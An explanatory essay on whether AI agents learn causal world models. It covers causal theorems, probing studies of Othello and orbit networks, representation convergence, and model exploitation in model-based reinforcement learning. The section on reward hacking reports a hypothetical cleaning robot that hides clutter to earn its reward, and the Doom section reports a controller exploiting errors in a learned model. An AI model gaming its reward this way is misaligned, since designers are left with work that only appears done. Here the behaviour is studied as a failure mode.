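In all these theorems, the agent's policy can depend on a description of the shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. The doctor on the new ward fits this definition well, since colleagues will say which drug the patients have had. But the tests on air pressure require an agent to understand "someone has forced the pressure low" even though it has never seen the pressure. An agent that can use this information already has some concept of pressure, or at least a way of connecting the word with storms.

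Richens and Everitt reply that coping with unannounced shifts is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge. That is correct, but sometimes no agent can cope with them. A needle stuck at a low reading looks the same as one that is working and reads low, so an agent that sees only today's reading can't keep its average loss below about 0.05 in both the normal environment and the one where the needle is always stuck. If the limit is stricter than that, no such agent exists and the theorem applies to none.

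An agent with a memory can do better. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes planning with a joint belief about the environment's state and which shift has occurred. Suppose the sailor thinks there is a 5% chance that the barometer has been permanently stuck since Monday. If the sailor uses only the readings and treats days as independent, the sailor should take the umbrella for the first three low readings in a row and leave it behind on the fourth. This method still relies on a causal model, because the sailor must know that a stuck needle doesn't affect the weather.

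#### Changes the theorem leaves out

Mixtures of interventions can produce any probabilities for the existing variables, but they don't cover the shifts that Richens and Everitt set aside, such as adding a variable or using a harbour log that records the weather only on days when boats went out.

Which variables affect which others may also depend on circumstances. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) questions the common assumption that one fixed set of causal rules governs an environment. Its agent looks for hidden states that switch the environment between causal graphs, and runs experiments to learn which graph applies in each state. In tests that included a robot arm, the method adapted to contexts it hadn't met before. We could combine these graphs into one by adding the hidden state as a variable, but the agent would still have to discover that variable.

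"Almost all" environments is also a weaker claim than it sounds. The exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, a variable may change a payoff's spread but not its average, so an agent that cares only about the average never has to respond to it. Such exceptions have probability zero if the environment's parameters are drawn at random, but engineers often design systems so that effects cancel. If the agent is allowed some regret, near-coincidences matter too, because it can ignore any link whose effect on its payoff is small enough.

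The most demanding assumption is that the agent can handle interventions on every variable upstream of its utility. Nobody can create storms at will, so a real sailor who believes that storms move the barometer's needle may never encounter the shift that would show this is false. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal model. The sailor may only need to know that a broken barometer doesn't indicate the weather.

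### Coping by other means

An agent doesn't need to know the causes in advance if it has time to relearn and can survive its early mistakes. After the needle sticks, it can count storms for a few months, find that they come on about 31% of days, and leave the umbrella at home. It loses at most 0.09 a day while it learns. Causal knowledge can still speed up relearning. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) found that, among models of a cause and its effect, the causal model adapted faster by a large factor when the intervention was on the cause.

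Other agents cope with change because their designers built in a regularity. An image classifier that ignores where an object appears will still work if someone moves the object, even if it has no causal model. Richens and Everitt accept that such shortcuts may be good enough for many real tasks. But ignoring position does not help if the lighting changes, and their theorem applies to agents that handle the whole range of shifts.

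A causal model can also predict less accurately than a non-causal one until the environment changes. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) used a hypothetical example in which models predict the risk of lung cancer, first in an observational study and then in a clinical trial. The model without causal constraints made smaller errors on data like its training data, but the causally constrained model made smaller errors when the relationships among the patients' characteristics changed.

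*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) examined what an explicit causal graph adds to a learned model of several interacting agents. The graph acts as a mask that limits which variables can influence which predictions. The mask made little difference when only the agents' policies changed, and helped most when the joint state of the system shifted. Scrambling it made the model perform much worse in new conditions.

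The cases where the mask made little difference are consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which concerns the information in an agent's policy. A network can learn causal relationships without being given a graph. It may instead have learned a shortcut that works under the shifts in the experiment, and we can't tell which from good scores on those shifts alone.

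## Testing what a trained system has learned

To tell whether a network has learned the causes or only a shortcut, researchers can check its predictions on new data, read its internal activity, change that activity and see how the network's behavior changes, or test how it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. Each test is harder to pass with the wrong model than the one before it.

### Predicting new data

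The usual test is to hold back some data during training and check the network's predictions on it. The model in which the barometer needle causes storms will keep passing this test on new days as long as nobody moves the needle by hand. A high score also means little when most of the predictions are easy.

A perfect score for legal moves in every possible position would prove that a program had captured the rules of a game, but a program can score nearly as well without containing any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99%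 of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Two taxi routes that end at the same junction allow exactly the same onward directions, while routes that end at different junctions differ in at least one onward sequence, though it may be many turns long. A network with a coherent street map should get both comparisons right.

They tried this on transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. They had trained these networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, where the real map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two junctions. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the routes implied, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets.

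The networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A detour is an intervention, like pushing a barometer's needle, because it puts the car somewhere the network's own route would not have taken it.

### Reading a network's activations

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The best-known attempt to find a world model in them is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues. It used Othello, a game played on an eight-by-eight board, in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the moves of 20 million randomly played games, written as lists of squares, without giving it the board or the rules.

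After training, the model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that the model hadn't memorised the games, another copy was trained without any game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes, which are small programs that predict from the activations whether each square is black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 26% of the time on the untrained network. Training had evidently put information about the board into the activations.

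The linear probe's failure depended on how the researchers labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation in the same network by labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and similar board features across the models.

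A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, or that stands for something else. Suppose a network stores only the barometer's reading, which is right 95% of the time. A probe trained to report air pressure would also be right 95% of the time, even though the network doesn't represent pressure separately from the reading. Richens and colleagues add that researchers train probes using the right answers, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in each.

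### Changing the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. In one example, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for square E6 changed from a white disc to a black one. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer because the network's own calculations partly restored the original board. The network's predicted moves then changed to fit the edited board, which is good evidence that it uses this representation to choose moves.

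The same experiment on an agent with a barometer would reveal less about causes. Suppose experimenters change the agent's stored reading from "low" to "high", and the agent leaves harbour. It would do this whether it thought the barometer's needle caused storms or understood air pressure, since either way it would treat a high reading as a sign of good weather. The edit changes the agent, not the weather, so it can show that the agent uses a representation but not that its causal beliefs are true.

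Richens and colleagues also warn that using such experiments to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The experimenter expects an agent with a model to respond sensibly to an edit, as if the world had changed. But Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that behaves well under a wide enough range of interventions must have a causal model. Assuming that the agent will behave this way is therefore close to assuming that it has a causal model.

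The warning applies less to the Othello experiment, because Li and colleagues observed the new moves rather than assuming them. It matters more when researchers require sensible responses to edits before counting anything as a model. An agent whose model predicts well but gets the causes wrong might then fail the test and appear to have no model.

### Extrapolating from a few examples

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a gravitational force, using laws that also helped solve many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned Newton's laws. They reasoned that if it had, it should also use the quantities in those laws, such as force, when learning a new task from little data.

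Their method is called an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when many fit the examples. In their simplest experiment, a walker moves along a line of five positions. The network receives only the moves (left, right or stay) and learns to predict which move could come next. If the walker starts at position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2.

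To test the network, the researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1. They train a copy of the network further (fine-tune it) on 100 labelled sequences, then have it label new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, using a fresh copy each time. If the network represents positions, every copy should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position, and many of the copies should give different labels to two that end in different positions. The probe scores each of these properties separately, with 1 for ideal performance and 0 for an uninformative network.

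#### The orbit study

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into 20 billion tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token.

It predicted orbits in new solar systems well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay put. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

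For the inductive bias probe, the labels were weighted sums of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities in Newton's account. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, the force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

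F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. For one sample of systems, the search returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. For another it returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

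A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its path doesn't reveal the force on it. One might object that this made the task unfair. The researchers partly met this objection by including two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which is enough to determine the missing constant. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The implied law was still wrong, because its force fell off exponentially with distance.

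A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models in mid-2025. Each received the positions in a solar system and ten of the forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most results were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and all three models are now out of date.

#### The line and Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five types of network on the five-position line and on Othello. All of them had learned to predict legal moves, with success rates of 100% on the line and over 99% in Othello. Their probe scores were much lower:

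| Network | Line: same position, same label | Line: different positions told apart | Othello: same board, same label | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

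In Othello, learning to predict moves didn't improve the transformer's score on either measure.

The networks seem to have kept little more information about the board than they need to list the legal moves. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was worse at telling such boards apart (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. Similarly, a frog that groups salt levels by how well its eggs will do there ignores differences between levels that are equally good for its eggs.

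These results conflict less with the probes of Othello-GPT than they seem to. An error rate of 1.7% per square is about one wrong square per board, so a network could pass Li and colleagues' test and still rarely represent the whole board correctly.

The inductive bias scores may also understate what the networks learned. Vafa and colleagues trained them to report which player had more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one that started from scratch, so learning to predict moves had taught it something useful about the board. They say that networks with better probe scores did better on this and two similar tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, but they don't say whether these were positive or negative. The RNN told different boards apart better than any other trained network in the table, but did worst of them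 on all three tasks.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit network had failed and found that three changes were enough to produce a Newtonian representation.

The first change was to stop dividing space into bins. At the start of training, a transformer treats two neighbouring bins as no more alike than any other two. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read each bin's coordinate from it with a weighted sum. The reading had an R² of only 0.86, where R² is the share of the variation accounted for and 1 is a perfect fit. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in the network's representation of space, and a network that can't work out distances cannot learn a law that depends on them. Using fewer bins helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary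 numbers.

With ordinary numbers, each prediction became part of the input for the next, and small errors grew over many steps until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues therefore also added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. Its predictions were then better than those of the networks that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

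But it still didn't represent forces well. The third change was to let it see only the last two positions instead of the last 100. If the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees only two positions has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. It has to work out the acceleration to predict well.

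Liu and colleagues used linear probes to measure what each network had learned:

| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long memory had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. Its long-range predictions were more accurate than the other network's, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by their predictions would therefore have favored the one with the poorer representation of force.

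The difference should matter after an intervention. Suppose a rocket pushes the planet onto a new orbit. Once the network with the short memory has received two positions on that orbit, it can predict the planet's motion as before. The other network's input still includes dozens of positions from the old orbit, and no single ellipse fits both the old and new positions. Liu and colleagues did not run such a test and only speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

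They showed that the failure Vafa and colleagues found came from particular design choices and not from a general inability of transformers. But they limited their transformer's memory to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, so they did not show that a transformer would discover the law without help. Their task was also easier, with one planet at a time, the same time step throughout, and a sun whose pull was the same in every simulation. And since they relied on probes, we don't know whether their network would use forces when learning a new task from a few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

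Fine-tuning changes the network that researchers want to examine. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that this corrupts the physics the network has already learned. A bad result after fine-tuning is therefore less informative than a good one, because the fine-tuning itself might have caused it.

### Newer systems and LeCun's objection

Researchers can ask a large language model to write down its world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) did this with five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the world models they wrote for games ran properly, but only 28 of the 134 valid ones had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Most of the errors were extra structure. In more open-ended situations, all 27 attempts by Claude Opus 5 and all 27 by GPT-5.6 Sol ran, compared with 16 or 17 for each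 of the other three models.

A world model can differ from the reference without being wrong. All five language models disagreed with the reference on the same game, probably because there were several reasonable ways to formalise it. A world model that a system writes on request may also differ from the one it uses when it acts.

Other tests ask systems to use what they have learned. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) let people and AI models explore small grid worlds, then asked them to fill in missing parts of a scene, plan a route to a goal or say when the world's rules had changed. The five AI models did worse than the 517 people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (June 2026) describes an embodied test in which leading models did little better than chance at working out the results of several actions in a row, while people were highly accurate.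 Stronger models have appeared since, so these results may not hold for current systems.

Yann LeCun thinks the problem lies with language models themselves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his view that they are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. In an interview covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026), he argued that text captures only a narrow, abstract slice of human knowledge, so a system trained on text alone lacks a solid grasp of physics, causation and space. He said a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has received about the same amount of data through the optic nerves, which carry about 2 megabytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours.

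The comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Much of what a child sees in one second is the same as what they saw the second before, and children who are blind from birth still learn how objects behave.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest version of LeCun's claim, since it learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone. But the taxi and orbit studies support his suspicion that a system can predict sequences very well without a coherent model of what produces them. The orbit network failed to learn the force even though it was trained on the positions of moving bodies, the kind of data LeCun says text leaves out. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in five types of network trained on physical simulations. Their success depended heavily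 on the kind of physics, the time span and how far the test differed from the training data, and neither larger networks nor more complex data reliably fixed this. These studies suggest that physical data isn't sufficient for some kinds of understanding, though it may well be necessary.

### When separately trained networks agree

The tests described so far compare a network with a known answer, such as a street map or Newton's law. When nobody knows the answer, researchers can compare networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. It suggests that they are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", which it compares to Plato's ideal reality. The reasoning, which resembles the no-miracles argument,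 is that so many different networks would be unlikely to agree unless they were all getting something right.

To compare a vision network with a language network, researchers can give the first a set of pictures and the second their captions. For each item, they find its ten nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the ten items that the network represents most similarly to it, and count how many appear in both lists. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

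*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that other common measures make large networks look more alike than they are. Measures that compare all the items at once tend to give higher scores when networks use more numbers to represent each item, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, and deeper networks have many more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

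Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which picture went with which caption and counting only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that networks come to share the relations between items more than their exact geometry.

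*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that each sensor gives a different observation for every event. A barometer that is wrong 5% of the time doesn't do this, since a low reading can occur at either low or high pressure. Networks that learn from different imperfect sensors may not learn the same statistics.

### Shared reality or shared constraints

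Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the agreement differently. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as it can sense and act on it. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red light. Bosch and colleagues argue that a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, body, resources and experience, and that two systems agree to the extent that these overlap. Nayebi's proof is a precise example of how shared tasks can produce agreement, since it shows that nearly optimal agents facing the same tests must remember the same distinctions.

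In their view, the networks in most studies have representations similar to each other's and to those of human brains because they all share a human Umwelt. The networks learn from photographs that people took, sort objects into categories that people named, and often have designs inspired by human vision. Studies of such networks therefore can't show that every capable system represents the world in the same way.

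The two hypotheses also disagree about why systems represent the world differently. If all good systems converge on one representation of reality, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, the remaining differences should be random errors that shrink as systems improve. Bosch and colleagues point to differences that look systematic and useful. For example, most vision networks rely more on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Improving a network's performance also doesn't always make it more like a brain. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that today's networks are too small or were trained on too little data. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would represent the world as a human does, but nobody can run that experiment.

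Researchers could run a version of it with networks, training some on human photographs and others on echolocation, smells or the visual world of another species. They could vary the tasks separately from the inputs and compare the results using measures with Gröger and colleagues' correction. The results would favour the Platonic hypothesis if agreement between the groups kept increasing as the networks grew, until it matched the agreement within each group, and the Umwelt hypothesis if the networks stayed clustered by input and task. The researchers could also retrain each network several times from different random starting points. Errors should vary between runs, whereas useful adaptations should recur, and removing those adaptations should make the network worse at its own task.

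*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found evidence that models of the same environment converge, within limits set by their architecture. This result doesn't separate the two hypotheses, because both predict convergence among models that share a world and the objective of predicting it.

Finding one representation that every system shares wouldn't settle the matter either. Bosch and colleagues accept that vision, touch and echolocation could all lead to a representation of solid obstacles, which they explain as an overlap between Umwelten. This makes their hypothesis harder to refute, because they can attribute almost any agreement to a shared constraint. The dispute is about how much very different systems share.

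Even if trained networks agree completely, they may not have learned the true causes. Suppose researchers simulate two worlds, one following the true process in the barometer example and the other following the false model in which needles cause storms. Both worlds produce the same records as long as nobody touches the needle, so networks trained in different worlds should agree as well as networks trained in the same world. The two groups would differ only if the training data included days on which someone pushed the needle down at random.

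## Deciding how far to trust plans made inside a model

An agent that has only watched a barometer can use its model to choose actions it has never tried. Suppose each storm causes a loss of 1, and holding the needle up all day causes a loss of 0.05. Storms come on 31% of days, so the agent loses an average of 0.31 a day if it does nothing. If its model treats the needle as a cause of storms, it expects storms on only 12% of days when the needle is up. It therefore starts holding the needle up, expecting to lose 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 a day. Holding the needle doesn't change the weather, so the actual average loss rises to 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36 a day.

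The model has ranked a worse policy above a better one. Researchers call this model exploitation, because a planner searches for whatever scores well in the model. An action can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 2.5. With 1,000 plans, the figure is about 3.2. Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates, even though the estimates themselves are unbiased. This may partly explain why MuZero's scores fell in two Atari games when it ran thousands of simulations per move.

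### Fireballs in a learned copy of Doom

The best-known early demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It used a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained networks to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned copy of the game.

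In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller could sometimes make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the prediction network's internal memory, which is like letting a player see inside the game engine.

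To fix this, they made the copy less predictable. The network gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how random each draw is.

| Temperature | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random scores about 210 in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10, the copy's monsters never fired whatever the player did, so the controller had no chance to learn to dodge and failed without needing to find a trick. At higher temperatures, fireballs appeared and moved less predictably. This makes tricks that depend on exactly how the copy responds unreliable, while dodging still works. At 1.30 the copy was too difficult to learn from, and the real score fell, though it varied much less from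 game to game.

The added randomness didn't correct the model's errors, and Ha and Schmidhuber could choose a good amount of it only by playing the real game. Scores in the model's copy of the game were highest at a setting of 0.10, which wasn't the best setting for the real one.

### When a model can reverse two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general theory of these reversals. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Write J(π) for the average total discounted reward of policy π under one transition model, and J′(π) for its value under another. The two models are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

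J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π)

Usually one of the two models is the real environment. In the barometer example, π leaves the needle alone and π′ holds it up.

Only the order of the policies matters in this definition, so a model could get every value wrong and still rank them all correctly. Even a very accurate model could reverse two policies whose values are nearly equal. A model that gives every policy its correct value, which is the aim of value equivalence, can't reverse any of them.

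The theorems exclude pairs of models that rank all policies in the same order and models under which every policy is equally good. For the remaining pairs, the answer depends on which policies the agent can choose from.

If the agent may use non-stationary policies, which can behave differently at each time step, every remaining pair is exploitable. Suppose policies A and B have equal values in one model, but A has a higher value in the other. We can then give A a small chance of doing something that scores badly in the first model (or B a small chance of doing something that scores well). A now ranks below B in the first model but, if the chance is small enough, still ranks above B in the second.

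A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in the same state. For these policies, the theorem covers any "open" set, meaning one that contains, along with each policy, every sufficiently small adjustment to its probabilities. In each model, some direction of adjustment raises the policy's value fastest. If these directions differ between the models, some small adjustment raises the value in one and lowers it in the other, so the models rank the original and adjusted policies in opposite orders. If the directions match throughout the set, the two models must rank all policies identically, a case the theorem excludes. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent reversals, because those sets contain open sets.

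A finite list of policies need not produce a reversal, but the barometer agent chose wrongly from a list of only two. The paper also shows that for some lists, no two models can rank the policies differently without reversing the order of at least two of them. Its example has two states, in each of which one of two actions earns a point. One policy always picks the right action, one always picks the wrong action, and one picks the same action in both states and so is right in only one. These policies rank in the same order under every possible transition model. This is a negative result in the theory, but it is useful to a designer because no mistake about transitions could mislead an agent choosing from that list. A designer with a short list can also test each policy in the real environment.

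### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent's reward is a poor substitute for what its designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cupboards. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined reward hacking as a case where two reward functions rank two policies in opposite orders. The definition of model exploitation copies theirs, with transition models in place of reward functions.

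*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every case of model exploitation there is a matching case of reward hacking. To construct it, we keep the real environment and reward whatever the wrongly favoured policy does more often than the other one. In the barometer example, this means rewarding the agent for holding the needle up. An agent with a perfect model of the weather would then behave the same way as one whose model treats the needle as a cause of storms, so we couldn't tell from the needle-holding alone whether the agent's model or its reward was at fault.

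Some ranking errors can come from wrong rewards but not from a wrong transition model. Suppose each action earns a fixed reward in every state, and each policy repeats a single action. The transitions then have no effect on a policy's total reward, so only wrong rewards can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### The safe horizon

Designers may be willing to accept small reversals. The paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. To find when this is impossible, it uses the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. The lemma limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its real value.

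Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest total discounted reward possible. At each step, the simulated path separates from the real one with a probability of at most δ. In the worst case, one path then earns 1 at every step and the other earns nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the error in a policy's value is at most

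B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

and that no smaller limit would be correct. The original limit was h(h − 1)δ, which in effect lets paths separate again after they have already separated. If δ is 0.01 and h is 1,000, it allows an error of 9,990, even though no policy can earn more than 1,000. The new limit is 909.

If two policies are reversed by more than ε in both models, their values must differ between the models by more than 2ε in total. Each value can differ by at most B, so this is impossible when B is no more than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

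H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. The guarantee holds for discount factors up to about 0.909. At that limit, a reward 11 steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Reducing δ to a quarter of its value, 0.0025, extends the safe horizon only to 21.

### How much an agent can lose

These theorems don't show that an agent with an imperfect model will lose much, or anything. Two policies ranked in the wrong order may be almost equally good, or the agent may never consider them. An agent that thinks a barometer's needle causes storms still takes its umbrella on the right days as long as the barometer works normally.

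A plan within the safe horizon can also lose more than ε, because the guarantee only rules out cases where the agent's model and the true model rank two plans in opposite orders, both by a large margin. Suppose the penalty for holding the needle up were 0.18 instead of 0.05. The mistaken agent would expect to lose about 0.30 a day by holding it and 0.31 by leaving it alone, so it would still hold the needle to gain about 0.01. In reality, it would be 0.18 a day worse off than if it had left the needle alone.

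Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the model earns at most 2B less than the policy that is actually best. For δ = 0.01 and h = 11, B is 1, so the agent could lose at most 2 out of a possible 11. In a simple case, one action keeps the agent in a rewarding state, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of trapping it forever in a state with no reward. If the model swaps the two actions, the agent chooses the risky one and earns 10 instead of 11.

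The hardest part of applying this is finding δ, the model's largest error across all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. A model that is accurate almost everywhere but completely wrong about one action has a δ of 1, which reduces the safe horizon to 1 + ε. Nobody can calculate δ without knowing the real probabilities, so engineers rely on remedies that make exploitation less likely but don't rule it out.

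### Short rollouts

A rollout is a simulated run of a policy inside the model. Errors accumulate because each prediction becomes the input to the next, so researchers often keep rollouts short and start them from real recorded states.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, tested this on a robot that packs a phone into a box, a task with four stages and about 700 control steps. Their world model generates video of what the robot's cameras would see. When they simulated the task from the beginning, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. They compared several ways of training the robot:

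| Training | Success in 20 real attempts |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% |
| Plus full-length rollouts, with a reward for finishing | 50% |
| Plus full-length rollouts, with a reward for each stage | 55% |
| Plus short rollouts, starting at each stage as often as full-length ones reached it | 20% |
| Plus short rollouts, starting equally often at each stage | 75% |

The difference between 55% and 75% is only four attempts and could be due to chance. The fall to 20% is harder to attribute to chance, because that robot completed the last stage in only 4 of the 18 attempts that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 for the robot that practised every stage equally. The choice of starting points mattered at least as much as the length of the rollouts.

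An agent can also plan a short way ahead, take one action, look at the result and plan again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns for an agent that swung up a two-link pendulum this way.

But shorter rollouts aren't always better. If a rollout stops early, many methods have to estimate the value of what would have followed, and these estimates tend to be too high for actions that are missing from the data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data, using 100 models at once. They stopped a rollout only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data, which often allowed hundreds of steps. The average score on 12 simulated movement tasks was 80.1. With a stricter limit, which a tenth of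 the recorded data would have exceeded, the average fell to 22.5. Zhou and colleagues' short rollouts avoided this problem because each ended with a judgement about whether the robot had completed the stage.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another remedy is to deduct something from the reward wherever the model is likely to be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

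Here r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u measures the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Engineers often measure u by training several models on the same data and seeing how much their predictions differ.

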